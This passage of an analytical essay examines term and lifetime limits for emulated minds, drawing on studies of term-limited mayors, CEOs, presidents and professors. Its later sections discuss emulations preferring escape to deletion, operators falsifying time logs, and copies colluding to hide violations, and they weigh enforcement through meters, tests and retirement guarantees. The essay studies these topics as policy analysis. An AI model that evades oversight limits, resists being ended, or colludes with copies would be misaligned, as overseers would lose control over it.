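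First-term mayors looked more honest than second-term mayors in 2003 and 2004, no different from 2005 to 2012, and more honest again from 2013 to 2015. Dahis and colleagues think the threat of prosecution may be part of the reason. Mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to face prosecution within five years than those elected in 2000 or 2012, and that threat applied to both groups.

If fear of prosecution can replace the hope of re-election, what happens after the term matters a great deal. A mayor who steals in her last month can still go to prison, but nobody can punish a copy after deleting it. An operator who instead pauses the copy or retires it to a slow speed keeps some influence over how it behaves on its last day, particularly if its retirement fund depends on a final audit. In Brazil, local media seem to have had an effect similar to that of prosecution, so watching a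 copy closely until it ends might also help, provided it still has something to lose.

### Chief executives and long investments

A chief executive who funds research near retirement may leave before it earns anything. *Executive incentives and the horizon problem* (Dechow and Sloan, 1991) found that chief executives of companies with substantial research programmes spent less on research in their final years. The cuts were smaller when the executive owned more of the company's shares.

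Other researchers disagree about both the finding and its cause. Gibbons and Murphy (1992), in *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, expected to find the same cuts, but research and advertising budgets tended to be largest in an executive's last years. Companies doing badly may cut research and replace the chief executive at about the same time, which would make her approaching departure look like the cause of the cuts. *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* adds that research budgets are public, so a board can see an executive cutting them. It cites evidence that pay committees adjust contracts near retirement to prevent such cuts.

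Changing the contract might not completely solve the problem. In the model in *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short‐Termism*, a company delays part of the manager's pay to discourage her from manipulating short-term results. Even under the best contract, her pay becomes very sensitive to short-term performance in her final years, and she manipulates results more.

Shares could work better for an emulation, since its lineage can keep them after it ends. Suppose a copy has one week left and can either finish a report that makes it look good today or fix a fault that will cause a failure in ten years. If its lineage owns part of the project, fixing the fault benefits minds very like its own. Whether that motivates the copy depends on how much it cares about those minds.

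### Goals when time is short

Even an unselfish mind can change its priorities near the end. The psychologist Laura Carstensen argues that people who expect a long future tend to look for knowledge and new contacts, while those who feel that time is short care more about emotional meaning and people they already know. She thinks this partly explains how people's goals change with age, because older people usually have less time left.

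In a 1990 study, Barbara Fredrickson and Carstensen asked people whether they would rather spend a free half hour with a close relative, the author of a book they had just read, or a new acquaintance with whom they seemed to have much in common. Older people tended to choose the relative. Younger people did so more often when they imagined they were about to move far away. In later work with Helene Fung and Amy Lutz, older people's preference for familiar company weakened when they imagined that a medical advance had given them another twenty years. In Hong Kong, younger people also came to prefer familiar company shortly before Britain handed the city to China in 1997.

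These results suggest that an ending can matter even if nobody is about to die. However, much of the evidence comes from asking people to imagine whom they would spend half an hour with, and Carstensen's own group produced many of the early confirmations. Other tests of the theory have been mixed. Reed, Chan and Mikels combined 100 studies in 2014 and confirmed that older people favour positive over negative information more than younger people do. That fits the theory, but comparing age groups can't show that a shorter future causes the difference. Grühn, Sharifian and Chu (2016) tested the explanation more directly and found that people who saw their future as limited tended to feel worse, the opposite of what the theory had led researchers to expect.

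If emulations react as Carstensen expects, a researcher with a month left might stop learning new methods and spend more time with old colleagues. That would hurt work that depends on exploration, but it might help someone who has to train a successor. A spur that thinks of its end as forgetting an hour's work may not feel that its time is short, so it might not react at all.

### How fast willing minds could spread

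Shulman expects lineages that accept deletion to make up most of the population in an unregulated market, because he thinks accepting it makes them more productive. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage in productivity could let a lineage outbid the others for computers. He also thinks a country that banned deletion might fall behind one that allowed it.

Suppose that ten per cent of emulations are willing to be deleted, and that in every round of copying their numbers grow by 20 per cent relative to everyone else's. The ratio of willing to unwilling minds starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.2 each round:

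rounds until half are willing = ln(unwilling ÷ willing at the start) ÷ ln(1 + advantage)

This gives ln 9 ÷ ln 1.2, or about twelve rounds. After another twelve, about 90 per cent would be willing.

| Willing at the start | Copying advantage per round | Rounds until half are willing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 20 per cent | 12 |
| 10 per cent | 1 per cent | 221 |
| One in a thousand | 20 per cent | 38 |
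| One in a million | 20 per cent | 76 |

If each round took an objective month, about as long as Hanson's economy takes to double, twelve rounds would take a year. This could happen without any individual changing her mind.

Deletion saves the most on short tasks and may save nothing on a job that takes decades to learn. Minds that accept deletion might therefore take over the short tasks, while others keep the long careers.

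Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that an emulation can accept an end without being devoted to a group. Under an ordinary contract, it might start life with certain resources and agree to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He expects some selection for minds that accept such terms peacefully, but probably much less than loyal devotion would require. If half of all volunteers would sign such a contract and only one in a thousand had that kind of devotion, signers would already make up half the population, while devoted minds would need 38 rounds of selection to reach that share.

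Hanson also thinks devotion could have a drawback. Evolution and culture have long shaped people to work in loyal teams, so making them even more loyal might reduce something else, such as mental agility. If devotion reduced the willing group's growth by 20 per cent in each round, its advantage would become a disadvantage (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96) and its share would shrink.

A legal cap would also affect which people agree to be copied, even without competition. If consent is required and every copy is deleted after a year, only people who accept deletion will volunteer. Many more might agree if copies instead left their posts after a year and lived on at human speed. A harsher ending therefore leaves operators with fewer people to choose from, and those people may be unusual in ways unrelated to their skill at the job.

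### Does accepting a short life mean a short horizon?

Someone who does not mind ending next week may still care about what happens long afterwards, since people regularly make sacrifices for a future they will not see. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times, if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Someone who wants as much good as possible to happen might agree to end if a replacement would do more good.

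Others might accept deletion because they see it as forgetting rather than dying. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought she dies. As Shulman notes, the question was about one person and a single successor, so the answers don't show how the philosophers would feel about ending while a sibling copy carried on.

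A lineage could also strengthen these attitudes on purpose. Suppose an emulation that cares only about its own future selves is about to split into two copies. It cares about both equally, so it would want them to care about each other. Shulman points out that even a self-interested mind therefore has a reason to make its copies more willing to sacrifice themselves for one another.

But a person might also accept deletion because she is depressed, or because she has never cared much about the future. She would consent and not resist, just like the soldier, so if the market rewarded only that behaviour, operators would copy them both. Operators who wanted minds that care about the long term would have to test for that separately.

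Researchers could start three copies from one saved state and give each the same choice between an easy afternoon and several hours spent fixing a fault that will cause harm in ten years. They would tell the first copy that it has a century left and the second that it has a day. The third would also have a day left, but would know that its lineage will see what it did. If all three fix the fault, the short lifetime has not made the mind care less about the distant future. If only the second leaves it, the mind probably cares more about its reputation or its lineage's approval than about the harm. If the second and third both leave it, concern for the lineage isn't enough to make a short-lived copy do the work.

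A long horizon is not always reassuring. Shulman imagines a war in which an attacker could destroy its enemy but would lose 90 per cent of its own people to retaliation. People who feared for their own lives would probably not attack. A lineage that could replace its dead from saved states might regard the losses as little worse than ordinary deletion. Minds that accept their own end for a cause are therefore harder to deter, so it matters more what the cause is.

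### Staggered terms

Even self-interested minds with fixed terms can keep cooperating if their terms end at different times. The economist Jacques Crémer showed this in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (1986), with a model in which every member eventually leaves but the organisation continues.

Suppose a team has five members. Each serves for five months, and every month one leaves and another joins. A member who works hard loses 3 points, and her work gives all five members, including her, 1 point each. If they all work hard, each gains 2 points a month. But any one of them would be 2 points better off that month if she stopped, since she would save 3 points and lose only 1.

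The team agrees that everyone works except the member in her last month. If anyone else stops, nobody works again. In a normal month, four people work, so each of them gets 4 − 3 = 1 point and the departing member gets 4. A member in her fourth month could gain 2 points by stopping early, but she would lose the 4 points she expects next month. A newcomer who stopped would gain 2 and lose 7. Each member therefore does better by working until her last month, even though they all know exactly when they will leave.

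If all five joined and left together, none would have a reason to work in the last month or, by backward induction, in any earlier month. An organisation that uses week-long copies could avoid this by starting one copy each day, so that only one in seven was ever on its last day. It could also prevent that copy from doing anything irreversible.

Newcomers can carry out the threat only if they know what earlier members did. Copies that start from the same saved state remember none of it, so they would need a reliable record that no departing member could alter. Members must also expect the organisation to continue. If they learned that it would close on a certain date, they would all have the same last month.

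Staggered terms help dishonest teams as much as honest ones. Five inspectors who take bribes could use them to keep their scheme going even after all five had left, with each newcomer staying quiet in return for a later share. Replacing all five on the same day would break up the scheme, but it would also mean that the members of an honest team all reached their last month together.

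## Why and how a limit would be evaded

Dishonest inspectors would lose their bribes when they left, so they would have a reason both to stay and to recruit successors. Honest inspectors might want to stay too, especially if their terms ended in deletion. Somebody would therefore have to enforce a limit on running time, sometimes against people and emulations who had agreed to it.

### Who gains from extra time

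An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed gains 2.7 subjective years by staying one objective day past its limit. Shulman thinks that minds that care about their own survival would rather escape than be deleted.

An employer gains from evading the limit if the emulation was expensive to train. Suppose a specialist needs 20 subjective years of training and the cap is 40. Each of her 20 working years then requires a year of training. If her employer secretly kept her running for 200 subjective years, each working year would require only about six weeks of training.

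Many employers would have a legal alternative nearly as good as breaking the cap. If the cap applies to each chain of memory, they can save a specialist's mind state a year before she reaches it and start a copy from that state whenever they need one. Each copy works for a year, and the employer never runs out of experienced workers. Breaking the cap would be worthwhile only if the job needed one mind to keep learning past it. The specialist gains nothing from this, unless she thinks of the copies' lives as her own.

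Governments might also want to escape a limit. Shulman thinks an emulation economy might double in size within weeks, so a country whose rules slowed its growth could soon lose economic and military power to a less regulated rival. The country might then abandon its rules, or the rival might spread its own values, by force if necessary. Suppose two countries are identical except that one has a cap, which lowers its economic growth rate by five per cent. If the uncapped economy doubles every month, it will be 52 per cent larger than the capped one after a year, whereas if it doubles every fifteen years, the same gap will take 180 years to develop.

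This argument applies only to limits that reduce growth. Shulman expects short-lived copies to be more productive at many tasks, so in those tasks rivalry would weaken a rule against short lifetimes but not a rule requiring them. The pressure to evade a cap would be greatest in work that takes decades to learn, such as some scientific research. A government might quietly exempt its weapons laboratories while keeping the cap for everyone else.

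Shulman's remedy is some form of global governance strong enough to control this competition. Hanson agrees that strong global coordination could regulate copying, but points out that it would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. If each emulation needs 20,000 high-end chips, as the 2026 memo estimates, an illegal copy would be difficult to hide. But emulations probably won't be fast and cheap enough to make a cap urgent until each needs far less hardware, which will also make them easier to hide.

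### What counts as a year

If a limit is vague enough, nobody needs a hidden computer to evade it. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* that anyone who can count can tell when a president has reached the limit, but an emulation's subjective time is harder to count.

A cap has to follow subjective time, which regulators might try to measure by counting the time steps the software simulates. At a tenth of a millisecond per step, 100 subjective years take about 32 trillion steps. If engineers doubled the length of each step and the model still worked, the same number of steps would cover 200 subjective years, so regulators would have to count simulated seconds instead.

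Deciding whether to count time off raises a similar problem. Hanson expects emulations to work for perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day, so a cap of 100 years that counted only working hours would let them live for 200. If all running time counted, an employer could obey the cap but make a worker's life much worse by pausing her whenever she had no work to do, so that she spent almost all of her 100 years at work.

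An emulated official could evade a term limit by slowing down. If her term were 100 subjective years, she could run at a thousandth of human speed and keep her title for 100,000 objective years. A term limit for emulations would need to set both a subjective and an objective maximum, and end the term when the official reached either one.

The rule must also specify whether copies share an allowance of subjective time. If every copy starts from zero, an operator can save a mind on its last day and restart it as a new one. Counting the time the original had already lived against each copy's limit closes this loophole, but employers could still save a mind a year before its limit and run that final year repeatedly. A single allowance for the original and all its copies would prevent that too, but a thief who ran many copies of a stolen saved state could quickly use it up.

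A successor who receives all of a mind's notes is harder to classify. Suppose an operator restarts an old saved state of a judge and gives the copy a complete diary of her predecessor's century in office. Most people would probably call the copy a new mind that has read a long diary. If engineers also gave her half of the connections that had changed during that century, it would be much less clear whether she was a new mind.

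The right answer depends on the limit's purpose. If people fear rigidity, the copied connections matter most, and the regulator could add years to the successor's clock in proportion to how many she received. If they fear that one person will hold power too long, the diary may matter just as much, because it can carry over the old judge's plans and alliances.

Whoever tracks an emulation's subjective time can also misreport it. The operator has the most detailed logs, but has a reason to falsify them if it profits from extra time. The emulation remembers roughly how long she has lived, but she may see only the dates that the operator shows her, and she cannot know how many other copies of her are running.

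### Presidents who stayed on

Versteeg and colleagues examined 234 occasions since 2000 on which a president's last permitted term was due to expire, in 106 countries. They found 60 attempts to get round the limit, 40 of which succeeded. Versteeg and colleagues report that about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their last term tried to stay, or about half if the strongest democracies are left out. Most of the methods have an equivalent for emulations:

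| What presidents did | Successful attempts | Equivalent for an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Amended the constitution | 25 of 40 | A legislature raises or abolishes the cap |
| Adopted a new constitution and restarted the count | 5 of 5 | Engineers modify a mind and register it as a new one |
| Relied on courts to reinterpret the limit | 5 of 6 | A tribunal decides that time off does not count |
| Sought a successor they could control | 2 of 6 | Another copy from the lineage takes the post |
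| Delayed the election | 3 of 3 | An emergency keeps the mind in office until a replacement is ready |

Several of these numbers are too small to show which method works best, and presidents presumably choose the one they think will work for them.

None of the presidents simply ignored the constitution. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because overstaying a fixed date is an obvious violation. China's government routinely violates the free speech clause of its constitution without amending it, but it did amend the limit on Xi Jinping's time as president. A clear limit may not stop a powerful ruler, but it can force the ruler to change the rules in public, which gives opponents something to organise against. This is a good reason to define an emulation's clock precisely.

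*Overstaying Their Welcome* (Grothe and Vaughan 2026), a report for the democracy group Freedom House, counts at least 36 countries whose current heads of state have changed the rules to stay in power or benefited from such changes. Russia's 2020 constitutional amendments set a limit of two terms but did not count those already served, so Vladimir Putin could stay in office until 2036. In 2024 Togo adopted a new constitution, under which its president moved to a powerful new post with no term limit.

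*Zimbabwe Constitution Amended to Extend President's Term* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that President Emmerson Mnangagwa signed a law in July lengthening presidential terms from five years to seven, which keeps him in office until 2030 instead of 2028. An operator could evade a limit in much the same way by redefining a subjective year.

In Versteeg and colleagues' study of presidents' attempts to evade term limits, popular resistance defeated most of the attempts that failed. Courts helped in 30 per cent of the successful attempts, and only Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped one. But Grothe and Vaughan describe how Senegal's Constitutional Council, with strong public support, blocked President Macky Sall's attempt to delay the 2024 election.

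Human resistance might be too slow to stop a fast emulated ruler. At a speed factor of 1,000, a week of protests gives her 19 subjective years to respond. A court case lasting six objective months gives her 500 more subjective years in office, so a court would have to suspend her before hearing the case. She could also install a loyal successor more easily than a president can, by choosing a copy of herself.

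This evidence is most relevant to emulations with political power. Presidents can often influence the legislature, the courts and the army, whereas an emulated accountant would have no such influence. More than 85 per cent of presidents who seek to prolong their rule govern countries that Freedom House rates as not free.

### Professors who no longer had to leave

American universities could make professors retire at 70 until 1994, when an exemption from the law against age discrimination expired. Under the old rule, about 90 per cent of professors still teaching at 70 retired within two years. Ashenfelter and Card (2002), in *Did the Elimination of Mandatory Retirement Affect Faculty Retirement?*, found that retirement rates among 70- and 71-year-olds fell by two-thirds after the rule ended. More than half of professors teaching at 70 then stayed for at least two more years.

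*Mandatory Retirement and Age, Race, and Gender Diversity of University Faculties* (Ho, Mbonu and McDonough, 2021) followed American law schools until 2017 and found that the share of professors over 70 rose from 1.4 to 14 per cent after mandatory retirement ended. Of those who reached 70 during this period, 39 per cent chose to go on working. A National Academy of Sciences report had predicted that ending mandatory retirement was unlikely to affect most universities, because most professors already retired before 70.

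These professors stayed because Congress had removed the limit, not because they had evaded it. Their behaviour afterwards suggests that many earlier professors had left on time without wanting to. A professor could not rewrite the rule, and the university that applied it also controlled her job. A cap on emulations might work equally well when the employer wants the worker to leave, but the professors are a much weaker parallel when the employer wants her to stay. Their case also shows that lawmakers can openly remove a limit if they decide it is unfair.

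People's willingness to retire seems to depend partly on what they would retire to. Ho and colleagues found a smaller effect at public law schools, which more often offered pensions that gave professors less reason to delay retirement. They also cite researchers who found no change in retirement at one university's professional schools and attributed this to well-paid opportunities elsewhere. Public and private schools differ in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that emulations would be more willing to leave if they had something good to go to.

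### What a mind stands to lose

An emulation that cares only about its own future has a reason to evade a cap if

chance of success × value of the extra time > chance of detection × what it would forfeit

Suppose that an attempt either succeeds or ends in detection. Success brings 100 subjective years on top of whatever the emulation would otherwise have had, and detection means immediate deletion. If the emulation values every subjective year equally, the enforcers have to catch this share of attempts to deter it:

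| What happens at the cap | What the emulation would forfeit | Share of attempts to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, now a week away | 1 week | 99.98 per cent |
| A pause, with a one in five chance of 100 more years later | 20 years on average | 83 per cent |
| 50 objective years of retirement at human speed | 50 years | 67 per cent |
| 50 objective years of retirement at a thousandth of human speed | 18 days | 99.95 per cent |

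A mind that faces deletion next week has almost nothing to lose, so even a tiny chance of escape is worth taking. Only a punishment worse than deletion would change this, and few people would want a regulator to have that power. A mind halfway through a 100-year career still has 50 years to lose. Enforcers should therefore expect most escape attempts near the end of a career, when self-interested minds also have the least reason to cooperate.

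Retirement gives the mind something to lose by evading the limit, but only if it expects to enjoy that retirement. Very slow retirement is cheap to provide, but in this example it deters evasion hardly better than deletion does. If the emulation expects civilisation to last only two more objective years, retirement at human speed offers it only two years of life, and enforcers must catch 98 per cent of attempts to deter it. If it expects 50 years but thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the operator will keep the promise, they must catch 95 per cent.

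The threat also gives an emulation a reason to obey only if it expects to keep its retirement by obeying and lose it by breaking the rule.

A regulator could deter employers with fines. If the regulator catches one violation in ten, the fine has to be at least nine times the profit from an undetected one. Governments are harder to deter, because a country that breaks a treaty loses only what other countries can take from it.

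Copies make enforcement harder. If 100 copies each try to escape and each has an independent one per cent chance, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. A mind that cares more about its lineage than about itself might think that chance worth losing the other 99. Hanson expects lineages to share legal liability, so a court could fine the whole lineage for one member's escape. But the other members would then have a reason to hide the escape, unless the court waived the fine when they reported it.

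Tests could also discourage evasion. In Hanson's scenario, emulations agree that others may sometimes place them in simulations they can't distinguish from reality. An emulation offered illegal extra time would have to consider that the offer might be a test. If half of such offers were tests, accepting one would succeed at most half the time.

### Making a limit hold

A regulator could meter every computer large enough to run an emulation and compare the readings with the operators' logs. Many emulations might welcome this. Hanson expects them to want reliable records of when they were copied, and he expects most to fear thieves who might copy and enslave them. Records that exposed stolen copies would also expose copies that had exceeded the lifetime limit.

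The meters do not depend on the honesty of the minds under the limit, but the inspections might, because only other emulations could keep up with fast ones. Suppose that five inspectors check the readings, that any one of them can raise the alarm, and that each has a one in ten chance of keeping quiet about a violation. All five will keep quiet in only one case in 100,000 if they come from different lineages and decide independently, but in one case in ten if they are copies of one mind and all decide alike. The copies might keep quiet much more often if the violator came from their own lineage.

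Limits on roles are easier to enforce than limits on life. An official has to give orders that others recognise, so a regulator can check who holds a post without searching every computer. But the limit has to apply to the power and not just the title. Putin obeyed a limit on consecutive terms by serving as prime minister from 2008 to 2012, and then returned as president. If another copy from the same lineage may take over, a role limit also depends on trusting that lineage. Requiring a successor from a different lineage would avoid this, though some experience would be lost.

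People in office should not be able to extend their own terms. Versteeg and colleagues note that many South Koreans think a single five-year presidency is too short, but that no one has proposed letting the current president serve longer. Regulators of emulations could similarly apply any increase in a cap only to minds appointed later. A powerful enough official might still change that rule.

Staggered terms would help here too, because the members of a board would not all want an extension at once. Candidates waiting for the next vacancy would also have a reason to report anyone who stayed too long. Versteeg and colleagues cite research suggesting that term limits can make even authoritarian governments more stable, because ambitious rivals who can wait their turn have less reason to plot a coup. Waiting candidates would be a weaker check if they were all copies of the current official,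 since they might be happy for her to stay.

Several parties could guarantee an emulation's retirement so that it does not depend on one employer's promise. If three guarantors could each pay the whole cost, and each had an independent one in five chance of failing, the chance that all three would fail is 0.8 per cent. A war or economic collapse could still ruin all three at once.

The guarantors would also need a fair way to withdraw retirement from an emulation who broke the rules. If one guarantor could do this alone, it might falsely accuse her to save money. If all three had to agree, a single friendly guarantor could protect her even if she was guilty. A majority vote would reduce both risks.

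An emulated mind's own lineage would be an obvious guarantor of her retirement, because its other members will one day need the same protection. For the same reason, they might keep supporting her even if she broke the limit. Their guarantee would make her retirement safer, but it would also mean she had less to lose by breaking the limit.
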